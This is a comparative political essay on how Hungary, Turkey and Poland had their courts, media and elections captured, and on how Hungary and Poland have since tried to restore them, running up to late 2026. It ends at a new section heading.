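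Five weeks before the vote, counterterrorism police seized a shipment of cash and gold bound for a Ukrainian bank. The Irish Times reports allegations that the raid was a ruse to support Fidesz's campaign message that Ukraine was corrupt and dangerous. Prosecutors have since questioned the force's former chief as a suspect. Orbán called the chief's dismissal the beginning of a "political purge".

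Fidesz's long-serving appointees were meant to obstruct a successor who had only a simple majority. They had much less protection against a successor who could amend the constitution that kept them in office.

Orbán conceded at once. It is unclear why he did not contest the result or use force, but his deficit of almost 15 points made the count hard to dispute. After the election, many state employees, including some in the security services, wrote to Magyar's team to pledge loyalty.

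RevDem's *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026) calls the defeat an anomaly, not the normal operation of a competitive system, and points out that it took sixteen years. That argument is weaker than it seems, because Fidesz won far more votes than any rival in 2014, 2018 and 2022, so those elections didn't test whether the system would keep out a more popular party. When Fidesz first faced a more popular party, the system failed to keep that party out. But Fidesz owed some of its earlier leads to its control of media and public money, so its past popularity doesn't prove that those contests were fair.

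### What the new government has done

Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026. His first bill ended the state of emergency and, over sixty pages, set out which of Orbán's decrees parliament would replace or phase out. A constitutional amendment in June limited prime ministers, including Magyar, to a lifetime total of eight years in office. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) points out that the limit applies retroactively and so bars Orbán from returning.

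President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, had about three years left in his term and refused to resign. Every law needed his signature, and a change made the year before had closed parliament's only route to impeaching him. In her July essay, Scheppele predicted that he would block the most important reforms and refer them to the constitutional court. But on 13 July parliament passed a seventeenth amendment that removed him, and he signed it. He told reporters that he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). He had little basis for an appeal, because a 2013 amendment introduced under Orbán bars the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

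The same amendment set an age limit for constitutional judges and capped service in parliament, at twelve years according to Scheppele. It also shortened the terms of other senior officials, reduced the number of cardinal laws and let the constitutional judges elect their own president again. The court's president, Péter Polt, lost his seat, along with several colleagues. Polt was a founding member of Fidesz and had been Orbán's chief prosecutor. Parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to the court in July and five more judges in September. Székelyhon's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság elnökét Magyarországon* (2026) reports that the judges elected Sonnevend president for three years on 2 November.

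In July the government took the news programmes of state television and Kossuth Radio off the air until it could restore their independence. The television channel showed a black screen with an apology for its past lies. The government also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office and set up an agency to recover stolen public assets. According to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, by November the government had abolished sixteen asset foundations that ran no universities, and it put the book value of the assets this returned to the state at 1.28 trillion forints.

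### Restoring checks or repeating Orbán's methods

Scheppele defends the July amendment even though she thinks it breaks the law. She tells Gultasli that Orbán's constitution let only the constitutional judges remove a fellow judge, so a court full of his appointees would never have done it. If reformers always follow rules that an autocrat wrote to protect his own people, they may never get past them. Poland's government, which lacks a constitutional majority, has faced that problem since 2023. Scheppele also argues that much of Magyar's programme limits his own power, since he accepted a term limit and made it easier for a successor to undo his laws.

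Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, writes that Magyar has turned Fidesz's "super-majoritarian weapons" against it, and doubts whether that is good for democracy. Daniel Hegedüs of the Institute for European Policy in Berlin told The Irish Times that Magyar faces few meaningful constraints beyond public opinion, his own popularity and perhaps the EU. Recovery therefore depends on his restraint. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls removing Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary.

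In 2012 Fidesz used an age limit to remove judges and a constitutional change to end the Supreme Court president's term early. Tisza used the same two methods in 2026 to remove constitutional judges and the country's president. Both parties filled the vacancies alone. Magyar's amendment is formally as valid as Orbán's changes of 2010, since two-thirds of parliament passed it and the president signed it. The better argument for Magyar is that Orbán lengthened his appointees' terms and made more policy difficult for his successors to change, while Magyar has so far done the reverse.

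On 3 November parliament passed a law to protect state assets 26 hours after receiving the bill, without public consultation. The new president, András Baka, whom Tisza had nominated, refused to sign it and sent it to the constitutional court. One clause let the holders of 60 percent of the units in a closed investment fund force a change of manager. On 3 December the court struck down parts of the law. Portfolio's *Elkaszálta a Tisza törvénymódosítását az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) explains that the judges accepted the aim of protecting public money but objected that the clause also covered funds in which private investors held the majority. They also wanted outgoing managers to be able to recover certain justified costs.

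Magyar reacted by complaining about a lobby of "oligarchs", though he later said he did not necessarily mean the court. Világgazdaság's *Megszólalt Kármán András az Alkotmánybíróság döntése után* (2026) reports that his finance minister accepted the decision and promised an amended bill. In Origo's *Én a helyében boldog lennék és sikerélményem lenne* (2026), the lawyer and blogger Botond Fülöp said Magyar should have been pleased, because a president and a chief judge his own party had chosen had stopped him and no judge had dissented.

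The ruling is encouraging, but the government lost only on details and can still pursue its main aim. Tisza's parliament had filled at least six of the court's fifteen seats by then, and the other judges were appointed during Orbán's years in power, so loyalty to one party can't easily explain a unanimous decision.

Other countries' experience is less encouraging. Scheppele cites research finding that, over the last thirty years, 90 percent of democracies that had recovered from autocratic capture suffered another autocratic episode within five years.

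On 2 December Magyar announced that the government would soon publish a bill on how to draft a new constitution, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. In September he had promised a new constitution and a new electoral law by 2030. Until the electoral law changes, a party with about half the vote can still win enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone.

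## Turkey under Erdoğan: from electoral dominance to a presidential system

In November 2002 the Justice and Development Party (AKP) won 34 percent of the vote in Turkey and came within four seats of a two-thirds majority in parliament. Orbán never received as large a seat bonus under Hungary's election law. The AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has governed since March 2003, first as prime minister and from 2014 as president. Parliament or the voters approved many of the changes that made him powerful. But Turkish courts have jailed far more opponents than Hungarian courts did, and after a failed military coup in 2016 Erdoğan ruled for two years under a state of emergency.

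### A third of the vote, two-thirds of the seats

The military government of the early 1980s had introduced a rule that a party needed 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. Only two of the 18 parties reached this threshold in 2002. According to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey, Parliamentary Elections, 3 November 2002* (2002), 45 percent of the votes went to parties that won no seats. The AKP's seat bonus from the rule shrank as more parties cleared the threshold, so it won fewer seats with more votes in 2007 and 2011.

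| Election | AKP vote | AKP seats (of 550) | Parties over 10% | Seat share minus vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34.3% | 363 | 2 | 32 points |
| 2007 | 46.6% | 341 | 3 | 15 points |
| 2011 | 49.8% | 327 | 3 | 10 points |
| June 2015 | 40.9% | 258 | 4 | 6 points |
| November 2015 | 49.5% | 317 | 4 | 8 points |

Erdoğan could not stand in the 2002 election because a court had convicted him in 1998 of inciting religious hatred after he recited a poem at a rally. The chief prosecutor was also trying to have the AKP dissolved. The new parliament, with votes from the main opposition, the secular Republican People's Party (CHP), amended the constitution so that Erdoğan could run in a by-election. He became prime minister five days after winning it.

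The reforms that pleased the European Union began before Erdoğan took office. The previous coalition passed a large constitutional package in 2001 and three packages of legal reforms in 2002, mostly to qualify for EU membership. The AKP went further. In 2003 it reduced the powers of the National Security Council's secretariat, which generals had used to supervise elected governments, and in 2004 it abolished the special state security courts. Many liberals supported the party because of these reforms, and the EU opened membership talks in October 2005.

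### The army and the old judiciary lose their veto

In 2007 parliament still elected the president, and the AKP nominated its foreign minister, Abdullah Gül. On the night of 27 April the general staff posted a statement on its website warning that the armed forces would defend secularism. Four days later the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of voting because fewer than two-thirds of deputies had attended. That quorum had not applied to earlier presidential elections, and it let the opposition block any candidate by staying away.

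Erdoğan called an early election and won it easily. The new parliament elected Gül in August, and in October voters approved a constitutional amendment that let them elect the president directly. The army, which was the only side to have threatened force, lost its informal veto over the presidency through an election and a referendum.

The old judiciary moved against the AKP again in 2008. Six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to dissolve the party for anti-secular activities, one short of the required seven. The court instead cut the party's public funding, a milder penalty that parliament had added to the law on parties only in March 2002.

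Meanwhile prosecutors were pursuing the army. In the Ergenekon case they accused officers, journalists and academics of running a secret network to overthrow the government, and in 2013 a former chief of the general staff received a life sentence. In the Sledgehammer case they accused officers of planning a coup in 2003, and courts convicted more than 300 of them in 2012. Prosecutors relied on ordinary criminal law, backed by police raids and years of detention before trial. Much of the evidence was bad. Some of the Sledgehammer files were dated 2003 but used software features introduced years later. Higher courts eventually threw out the convictions, but by then the government had promoted other officers.

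Weakening the army was partly good for democracy, but prosecutors also learned from the trials that they could keep the government's opponents in prison for years on weak evidence.

Many of the police and prosecutors behind these cases followed Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States who was then an ally of the AKP. His followers gained more influence through the referendum of September 2010, in which 58 percent of voters approved a package that restructured the highest judicial bodies. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17, and the council that appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors from 7 members to 22. Judges and prosecutors would elect ten of the council's members.

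Before the referendum, the CHP had challenged the package in the Constitutional Court, most of whose judges the AKP had not chosen. The court struck out a few phrases and let the rest go to a vote, so an independent court had accepted this step as valid. One of the deleted phrases would have limited each judge to voting for a single candidate. Without that limit, an organized group could win every seat, and a list that the justice ministry favoured and that included many Gülen followers won all ten.

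### Gezi and the break with Gülen

In late May 2013 police cleared a small protest against building over Gezi Park in Istanbul, and demonstrations spread to nearly every province. Police used tear gas, water cannon and plastic bullets, and at least eight people died. The crackdown weakened the freedom to protest, though the government changed no law at the time. Legal action followed in 2017, when police arrested Osman Kavala, a businessman who funded civic groups. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that Turkey was holding him to silence him and should release him. Turkey unlawfully kept him in detention and was not punished for it. In 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life in prison for trying to overthrow the government through the protests.

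The alliance with Gülen's movement collapsed in December 2013, when prosecutors arrested the sons of cabinet ministers in a corruption inquiry. Erdoğan called this a judicial coup. His government moved thousands of police officers to other posts, and in February 2014 parliament gave the justice minister much more control over the judicial council. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of that law two months later, but its rulings don't apply retroactively, so the council staff the government had already replaced did not get their posts back. Hungary's court presidents lost their jobs in a similar way.

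### The lost majority of June 2015

The AKP made an executive presidency central to its campaign for the June 2015 election. It lost its majority, falling 18 seats short, largely because the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) cleared the 10 percent threshold for the first time and took 80 seats.

When no coalition emerged, the constitution allowed Erdoğan to call a new election, which he set for 1 November. Meanwhile, the government's peace process with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, broke down. Laebens argues that the AKP rekindled the war as part of a successful strategy to win back votes, and that it drew Turkish nationalists into an alliance. But the PKK shares the blame for the fighting, because it at first claimed responsibility for killing two police officers in July. In October, the Islamic State bombed a peace rally in Ankara, killing about a hundred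 people. International observers reported violence and restrictions on the media (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Elections in Turkey offered voters variety of choices*). The AKP won 49.5 percent of the vote and regained its majority.

The repeat election was constitutional, but because of it, the first clear defeat of Erdoğan's career as a national leader did not change who governed. In May 2016 parliament passed an amendment lifting the immunity of deputies who faced criminal investigation. Part of the opposition helped pass it, as at least 19 of the 376 votes in favor came from outside the AKP and the far-right Nationalist Movement Party (MHP). In November police detained the HDP's co-leader, Selahattin Demirtaş, and eight other HDP deputies.

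### The coup attempt and the purge

On 15 July 2016 a faction of the military tried to seize power, bombed the parliament building and killed about 250 people. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement. The cabinet declared a state of emergency on 20 July and extended it until July 2018.

The government dismissed public employees without a hearing by listing their names in annexes to emergency decrees, which had the force of law under the constitution. The UN human rights office estimated in March 2018 that the authorities had dismissed 152,000 civil servants and arrested almost 160,000 people, though it is unclear how many arrests led to long detention. A commission that began reviewing dismissals in 2017 received about 127,000 applications and had accepted about 18,000 of them when it finished in 2023.

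The purge also reached the judiciary, which might have stopped it. The authorities dismissed around 4,000 judges and prosecutors, and the Constitutional Court expelled two of its own members, whom police had arrested. That October the court ruled that it could not review emergency decrees, although in 1991 it had held that it could check whether a decree really dealt with the emergency. The new ruling let the government issue emergency decrees without the court's review. Judges who had just watched thousands of colleagues lose their jobs had an obvious reason to avoid confronting the government.

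By February 2017 the government had closed 190 media outlets by decree and later allowed 23 to reopen, according to official figures cited by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, in its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017). The commission also cited a report that 151 journalists were in jail.

After the coup attempt, Turkey's government had good grounds to arrest the plotters and suspend officials who had helped them, but dismissing tens of thousands of teachers and clerks by decree was much harder to justify. In February 2017, nine weeks before a referendum on Erdoğan's powers, a decree unrelated to the coup attempt removed the election board's power to punish private broadcasters for one-sided campaign coverage.

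### The 2017 referendum

On 21 January 2017, parliament passed the eighteen-article amendment that created the presidential system, by 339 votes to 142. It needed 330, three-fifths of all deputies. Eleven deputies were in custody, but their absence, unlike that of Communists and Social Democrats from the Reichstag in 1933, did not lower the number of votes required.

The AKP and the MHP had won 357 seats between them, so some of their deputies must have withheld their support, and ten more would have defeated the amendment. The constitution required a secret ballot, but several deputies showed their votes openly, and opponents alleged that the parties used leftover ballots to identify dissenters. The Venice Commission called the breach of secrecy a serious flaw. The CHP announced that it would challenge the breach in the Constitutional Court, then decided not to.

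The campaign took place under the state of emergency, and several governors had banned public gatherings while parliament was debating the constitutional amendments. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey, Constitutional Referendum, 16 April 2017* records that three members of the Supreme Board of Elections and 221 chairs of lower boards lost their posts because the government had dismissed them from the judiciary.

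On 16 April the Yes side won with 51.4 percent on a turnout of about 85 percent. Proto Thema's *International monitors deliver scathing verdict on Turkish referendum* (2017) noted that Istanbul, Ankara and İzmir all voted No. After polls opened, the election board had announced that it would count ballots without an official stamp. International observers said this contradicted the law and removed an important safeguard against fraud. The board's head, Sadi Güven, said the ballots were genuine and that he did not want voters to suffer for officials' mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OSCE observers say Turkey referendum was plagued by inequality and biased media* (2017).

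Opposition parties said 1.5 million ballots were unstamped, enough to swing the result. The NZ Herald reported a margin of about 1.38 million, so discarding those ballots would reverse the result only if at least 96 percent of them were Yes votes. That is plausible if someone stuffed the boxes but not if officials merely forgot to stamp the ballots, and nobody has established which happened. The board's decisions are final, and no court can review them. OSCE/ODIHR had already recommended an appeals procedure in 2002, when the parties still trusted the board.

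Parliament changed the law in 2018 to make unstamped ballots valid. According to OSCE/ODIHR's *Turkey, Early Presidential and Parliamentary Elections, 24 June 2018* (2018), the same reform replaced party representatives with civil servants as chairs of polling-station committees. A year later, the election board cited breaches of this rule when it annulled Istanbul's mayoral election.

### What the presidential system changed

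The new system took full effect after the June 2018 elections, when Erdoğan won 52.6 percent of the presidential vote. It abolished the office of prime minister and the cabinet and gave their powers to the president, who may also lead a party.

The president appoints vice-presidents, ministers and senior officials without parliament's approval, and issues decrees setting the rules for senior officials' appointments. He also chooses four of the thirteen members of the judicial council, which decides judges' careers. The justice minister and his deputy, both presidential appointees, hold two more seats, and parliament elects the other seven members. A president whose allies control parliament can therefore influence who holds every seat on the council.

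The president can issue decrees on any matter of executive power, except certain basic rights and matters already covered by a statute. A statute overrides a conflicting decree. The Venice Commission doubted that this rule would help much in practice, because officials would tend to follow the president until a court ruled, and the Constitutional Court was slow. It also noted that under the constitution some subjects, such as the organization of ministries, can be regulated only by decree.

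Parliament also lost its strongest bargaining tool, the budget. If it fails to pass the president's budget in time, last year's budget stays in force, adjusted upward. Deputies can still embarrass a president by rejecting his budget, but they can't force him to negotiate.

Turkish officials argued that the old system had two rival executives and that the new one made a single elected person responsible. The Venice Commission accepted that a country may choose a presidential system, but it found that Turkey's had little in common with the American one, where the Senate confirms appointments and voters can change Congress halfway through a president's term. It predicted that electing the president and parliament on the same day would usually give one party control of both. The prediction was nearly right, though the AKP fell short of a majority in 2018 and has needed the MHP's votes since.

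A president may serve two terms, but can run again if parliament calls an early election during the second. Calling one takes 360 of 600 votes, and Erdoğan's alliance won 323 seats in 2023.

### Defeats in the cities and the cases against İmamoğlu

The AKP could still lose elections. In March 2019 the CHP won Ankara, and its candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul by about 13,000 votes. The election board annulled the Istanbul result because the 2018 law required polling-station chairs to be civil servants and some were not. As with the unstamped ballots, nobody could appeal against the board's decision, but İmamoğlu won the repeat election in June by about 800,000 votes.

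A 2016 decree let the interior ministry replace mayors accused of terrorism with appointed trustees. The ministry used it to take over most of the municipalities that the pro-Kurdish HDP or its sister party had won.

The opposition expected to win the May 2023 national elections, held amid high inflation and after an earthquake that killed more than 50,000 people. Erdoğan beat the CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, by 52.2 percent to 47.8 in a runoff. Voters had a real choice, but broadcasters heavily favoured the president. Kılıçdaroğlu then lost the party leadership to Özgür Özel by 812 delegate votes to 536. In the March 2024 local elections, the CHP won 37.8 percent of the vote to the AKP's 35.5, according to Newsbeast's *Πολιτικός σεισμός στην Τουρκία*.

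That autumn prosecutors began investigating municipalities run by the CHP. By July 2025 police had detained more than 500 people, and courts had jailed over 200 of them before trial, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah's *Imamoğlu handed prison sentence for insult, threat charges* (2025). Police arrested İmamoğlu in March 2025, days before he planned to announce his run for president, and he has been in prison since. The table below shows where the main proceedings stood in late November 2026. It draws on Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Jailed İstanbul mayor İmamoğlu sentenced to 2 years in insult case*, Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* and Daily Sabah's *Former Istanbul mayor’s trial adjourned amid 8 releases*.

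| Matter | State of the case | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling election board members "fools" | Two years and seven months, with a political ban (2022) | No |
| University diploma, which a president must have | University annulled it in March 2025; top administrative court upheld this on 19 November 2026 | Yes, in the administrative courts |
| Insulting and threatening Istanbul's chief prosecutor | One year and eight months (July 2025) | No |
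| Corruption at the Istanbul municipality | 436 defendants; prosecutors seek 828 to 2,352 years for him; adjourned to 4 January | No verdict |
| Political espionage | Second arrest order in October 2025 | No verdict |
| Insulting a district mayor | Over two years, with a ban, after two earlier acquittals (2026) | No |
| Rigging the CHP's 2023 congress | Two years and one month, with a ban (18 November 2026) | No |

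İmamoğlu denies the charges, and the judiciary denies acting under political pressure. Some of the corruption allegations could be true. But the diploma ruling could keep him out of a presidential election even without a criminal conviction. Akın Gürlek, the prosecutor İmamoğlu was convicted of threatening, has since become justice minister and therefore head of the judicial council. İmamoğlu says the authorities replaced 19 judges during his trials. Selective prosecution is hard to prove from a single case, but there are many cases here, and they multiplied after his party won.

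On 21 May 2026 an appeals court in Ankara annulled the CHP congress that had elected Özel, citing bribery of delegates, and put Kılıçdaroğlu back in charge. A few days later police entered the party's headquarters using tear gas, as LiFO's *Τουρκία* (2026) reported. Özel's supporters collected signatures from 833 delegates for a new congress, but Kılıçdaroğlu's interim leadership did not call one, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Ousted main opposition leader says he is establishing new party*. In July Özel and 90 other deputies resigned from the CHP and founded the New Party, which became the largest opposition group in parliament.

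On 17 November the authorities appointed a trustee to run Sözcü TV, which LB.ua's *Суд у Туреччині заборонив головному опоненту Ердогана займатися політикою* (2026) describes as the last big opposition channel. The congress verdict came the next day. The court acquitted İzmir's mayor, Cemil Tugay, who had moved to the AKP in October. It also acquitted two other defendants, so his acquittal alone doesn't prove that changing sides protected him. If one of İmamoğlu's bans becomes final, Istanbul's council can elect a new mayor, and the split in the opposition gives Erdoğan's coalition a chance to take the city it lost twice at the polls in 2019.

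Laebens coded Turkey in 2023 as an incumbent takeover, the label she also gave Hungary. The 2024 local elections showed that Turkish voters could still defeat the AKP at that level. In Hungary, though, the courts under Orbán never removed the leader of the main opposition party, and Péter Magyar was free to campaign.

### A plan or a series of reactions

Some critics think Erdoğan meant to concentrate power from the beginning. They often cite a remark attributed to him in the 1990s, that democracy is like a tram and you get off when you reach your stop. Others think he was reacting to real dangers. The army threatened him in 2007, judges nearly dissolved his party in 2008, and soldiers tried to overthrow him in 2016.

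Erdoğan's first years in power don't show whether he planned autocracy from the start. The EU's reforms weakened the generals, so he would have wanted them whether he was a sincere democrat or had a secret plan. His alliance with Gülen's followers is hard to reconcile with a careful plan, since it filled the police and courts with people who later turned on him. So is the direct election of the president, which began as a response to the Constitutional Court's quorum ruling.

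But threats explain the timing of Erdoğan's moves better than their direction. The AKP campaigned for an executive presidency more than a year before the coup attempt, and voters denied it the majority it needed, so the coup attempt made the change easier to pass but did not give him the idea. By then the army and the old courts had long since lost their veto, yet he kept seeking more power. In 2015, 2019 and 2024 voters threatened his power, and the government or its allies in the courts and on the election board responded by repeating elections or prosecuting the winners. The evidence fits a leader who improvised his methods but, at least from 2015, consistently refused to accept limits on his power. It doesn't show that he had the presidential system in mind in 2002.

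## Poland since 2015: captured courts and the difficulty of restoring them

In October 2015 Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative party of Jarosław Kaczyński, won 37.6 percent of the vote in Poland and 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. It won this narrow majority because one voter in six had backed a list that missed the entry threshold. PiS was always at least 72 seats short of the two-thirds of the Sejm needed to amend the constitution, but within three years it gained control of the constitutional court, the body that nominates judges, and public television. Its opponents won the 2023 election, but restoring these institutions has been much harder for them than capturing them was for PiS.

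### Capture by ordinary statute

The Sejm elects the Constitutional Tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms, and they take an oath before the president, who from August 2015 was PiS's Andrzej Duda. Just before the 2015 election, the outgoing centrist majority elected five judges, although two of the seats would become vacant only after the vote. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* describes how the new Sejm cancelled all five elections and chose replacements, three of them for seats that already had lawful occupants. Duda, who had refused to swear in the original five, swore in the PiS judges. In December 2015 the Tribunal, most of whose judges PiS had not chosen, ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled three seats but had no right to fill the other two, which meant that PiS had used a fair complaint about two judges to take three more seats.

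The Tribunal could not enforce its decision. Its rulings take effect when the government prints them in the official journal, so the government stopped printing some it disliked. Only six judges took part in the December 2016 vote on a new Tribunal president, according to Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026), and three of them held the disputed seats. Duda appointed their candidate, Julia Przyłębska, and after that the Tribunal seldom ruled against PiS on anything important.

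In *Sidestepping the Constitution*, Freeman (2020) argues that leaders often don't need a new constitution to concentrate power, and describes two other methods, both of which PiS used. Leaders can "colonize" an independent body by creating vacancies and filling them with allies. If a body is too well protected for that, they can "duplicate" it by giving its work to a parallel body they control.

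The Law and Justice government took control of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but does not say who elects them. Judges did until 2018. A law of December 2017 exploited this gap by giving the choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. It also ended the sitting members' terms early, which contradicted the constitution's fixed term of four years. The new council then picked the judges for a new Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court, which could suspend other judges and lift their immunity.

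Public television is an example of duplication. In December 2015 PiS let the treasury minister hire and fire the broadcasters' managers, and in 2016 it gave this power to a new National Media Council with a PiS majority. Both arrangements bypassed the broadcasting council that the constitution provides for.

| What PiS did | Courts that held it unlawful | What the PiS government did next |
|---|---|---|
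| Elected three Tribunal judges to filled seats (2015) | Constitutional Tribunal (2015), European Court of Human Rights (2021), EU Court of Justice (2025) | Kept the judges |
| Excluded the broadcasting council from choosing managers (2015) | Constitutional Tribunal (2016) | Ignored the ruling |
| Cut Supreme Court judges' retirement age from 70 to 65 (2018) | EU Court of Justice (2019) | Had already retreated after an urgent order in 2018 |
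| Let the Sejm choose the council's judges (2018) | Supreme Court (2019, 2022), European Court of Human Rights (2021) | Kept the council |
| Created the Disciplinary Chamber (2018) | Supreme Court (2019), European Court of Human Rights (2021), EU Court of Justice (2021) | Abolished it in 2022, after fines of €1 million a day |

PiS backed down only on the two steps where the EU Court issued urgent orders enforceable by daily fines. Polish courts had no such power. PiS lacked Orbán's two-thirds majority, and several of its main steps were unlawful but went unpunished.

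### How PiS lost in 2023

PiS remained the largest party in the October 2023 election, with 35.4 percent of the vote and 194 seats, but three opposition lists together won 53.7 percent and 248 seats. Turnout was 74 percent. International observers criticized biased public television and the government's use of state resources for its campaign.

The opposition was able to win the election largely because PiS had never been able to amend the constitution, which requires proportional elections to the Sejm. This let the opposition run as three separate lists without wasting votes. Under Hungary's election rules, which reward the largest party when its opponents are split, PiS might well have stayed in power. The opposition also ran the largest cities, and the American-owned broadcaster TVN remained critical of the government. PiS had passed a bill in 2021 to force TVN's owner to sell, but Duda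 vetoed it.

### Television by way of company law

Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023 and moved against public television six days later. A new law would have needed Duda's signature, so the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used company law. He dismissed the broadcasters' managers as the representative of their only shareholder, the state. The news channel went off the air, and PiS politicians held a sit-in at the broadcaster's offices. Duda vetoed a spending bill with three billion złoty for public media. On 27 December Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, citing the lack of money. The liquidators kept the channels running and did not need the National Media Council's approval.

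The government justified this with the Tribunal's ruling from 2016, before the court was captured. But the judges in that case had objected to excluding the broadcasting council, and Sienkiewicz also bypassed the council because PiS's allies now sat on it. In January 2024 the Tribunal held that he could not liquidate the broadcasters. The government ignored the decision, arguing that the Tribunal was no longer a lawful court. The official who kept the company register refused to record the television company's liquidation, but a judge later allowed it.

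### Three thousand disputed judges

The courts were a bigger problem than television because the council PiS had remade kept nominating judges until 2026. The Notes from Poland article *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) puts the number of these judges at around 3,000, in a country with about 10,000 judges. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled in several cases that a panel including such a judge was not a court "established by law", so people who lose before such a panel have grounds to complain.

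Rulings by the council's nominees can't simply be cancelled. If each of these judges decided only 200 cases a year, together they would issue 600,000 rulings annually, including divorces, inheritances and prison sentences that people have long relied on. Elections depend on these judges too, since a Supreme Court chamber staffed with the council's nominees certified the vote that brought Tusk to power.

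Since 2024, the justice ministry has discussed plans that would sort the judges into groups. Those who came straight from judicial training would keep their posts, since they had no other way into the profession. Judges who had accepted promotions would return to their earlier courts, and lawyers who had joined from other professions would leave the bench. In 2024, the Venice Commission advised against voiding all the appointments at once and wanted those affected to have access to a court.

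Any such plan needs the president's signature, or 60 percent of the votes in the Sejm to override his veto. That is 276 votes if every deputy takes part, and the coalition started with 248. Duda could also block a bill by sending it to the Tribunal for review. He did this with two laws to reform the Tribunal that the Sejm passed in September 2024, according to Népszava's *Botrányok közepette nevezte ki a lengyel államfő az alkotmánybíróság új elnökét*. This let the judges whom the laws would have affected rule on them. That December he made Bogdan Święczkowski, the national prosecutor from 2016 to 2022, the Tribunal's president.

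The coalition hoped for a friendlier president, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, narrowly won the 2025 election. In February 2026 he vetoed a bill that would have let judges elect the council's judicial members again. He called the bill "clearly unconstitutional" and said it could be used to remove judges whom the government feared (Free Malaysia Today, *Poland’s president vetoes bill restoring courts’ independence*, 2026).

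The government got around this veto by using PiS's own law, which let the Sejm choose successors to the council's judicial members when their terms ran out in May 2026. Judges across the country first voted on the candidates, and the Sejm had promised to respect the outcome. On 15 May the Sejm elected 15 judges by 235 votes to 18. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm wybrał sędziów do KRS. Pierwsza taka sytuacja od 2018 r* reports that PiS boycotted the vote, citing an order from the Tribunal to stop the election, and that one of its deputies accused the coalition of hypocrisy for using rules it had condemned for years. The same law reserved a place for each party's nominee, so a former PiS deputy justice minister also got a seat. OKO.press' *Ofensywa praworządnościowa. Sędzia SN Zawistowski nowym szefem KRS* (2026) reports that the council elected Dariusz Zawistowski as its chairman, the post he had held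 when PiS dissolved the old council in 2018.

This has been the coalition's cleanest success. The accusation of hypocrisy is partly fair, because politicians still made the final choice and had only promised to follow the judges' vote. A later majority could ignore such a vote.

The renewed council can nominate new judges, but it can't settle the status of those already appointed. Parliament passed a bill to do that, but Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November 2026, objecting that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's power to appoint them. The constitution lets the president appoint judges only at the council's request, so his argument depends on whether the body that made the requests from 2018 was the council the constitution means. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some judges fear the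 veto will lead to fines running into many millions, while others think it saved the courts from paralysis.

### One tribunal, two leaderships

The dispute over the Tribunal has escalated the most. For two years the coalition refused to elect judges to it and left its rulings unpublished, as PiS had done in 2016. The coalition changed course on 13 March 2026, when the Sejm elected six judges at once. Nawrocki swore in two of them. According to Interia's *Ślubowanie sędziów bez prezydenta. Zaskakujący przebieg uroczystości* (2026), his office explained that only two vacancies had arisen during his term, and that two more judges gave the Tribunal the 11 it needed for a full bench.

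The other four took their oaths in the Sejm in April, addressing an absent president, and Święczkowski refused to give them cases. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to stop obstructing them while the court considered their complaint. The Venice Commission concluded in October that the president has no power to second-guess the Sejm's choice. It added that if he will not cooperate, judges may take the oath without him as long as they observe the required form.

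By then the Sejm had elected two more judges. Nawrocki swore in one of them. The other, Maciej Berek, who had been a minister in Tusk's government until that summer, also took his oath in the Sejm. The coalition had now elected eight of the 15 judges, a majority if all eight were recognized as judges.

On 30 October one of the eight, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she was suspending Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and that she, as the judge with the longest career on the bench, was taking over. Police surrounded the building. Two days later they turned Święczkowski away, and Korwin-Piotrowska barred most of the staff, according to Gândul's *Președintele suspendat al Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia, oprit din nou de poliție*. Święczkowski spoke of a coup d'état, and Nawrocki of a forcible takeover of a constitutional body.

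Each side soon had a court ruling in its favour. On 10 November the Supreme Court annulled the suspension. Korwin-Piotrowska replied that only the Tribunal's disciplinary court could review the suspension, and on 26 November that court suspended Święczkowski for a further 12 months, according to RMF24's *„Żadnych resetów”. Kaczyński przemówił przed Trybunałem Konstytucyjnym*. Disputed appointees now hold the Supreme Court's most important posts, according to OKO.press' *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026). The Tribunal's disciplinary court operates under the leadership that Korwin-Piotrowska installed. Poland therefore no longer has a top court whose independence both camps accept.

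In early December the two leaderships were still issuing contradictory notices about whether the judges would meet on the 17th. Korwin-Piotrowska says the Tribunal under Święczkowski decided no constitutional complaints from citizens in 2026.

### Restoring the law by breaking it

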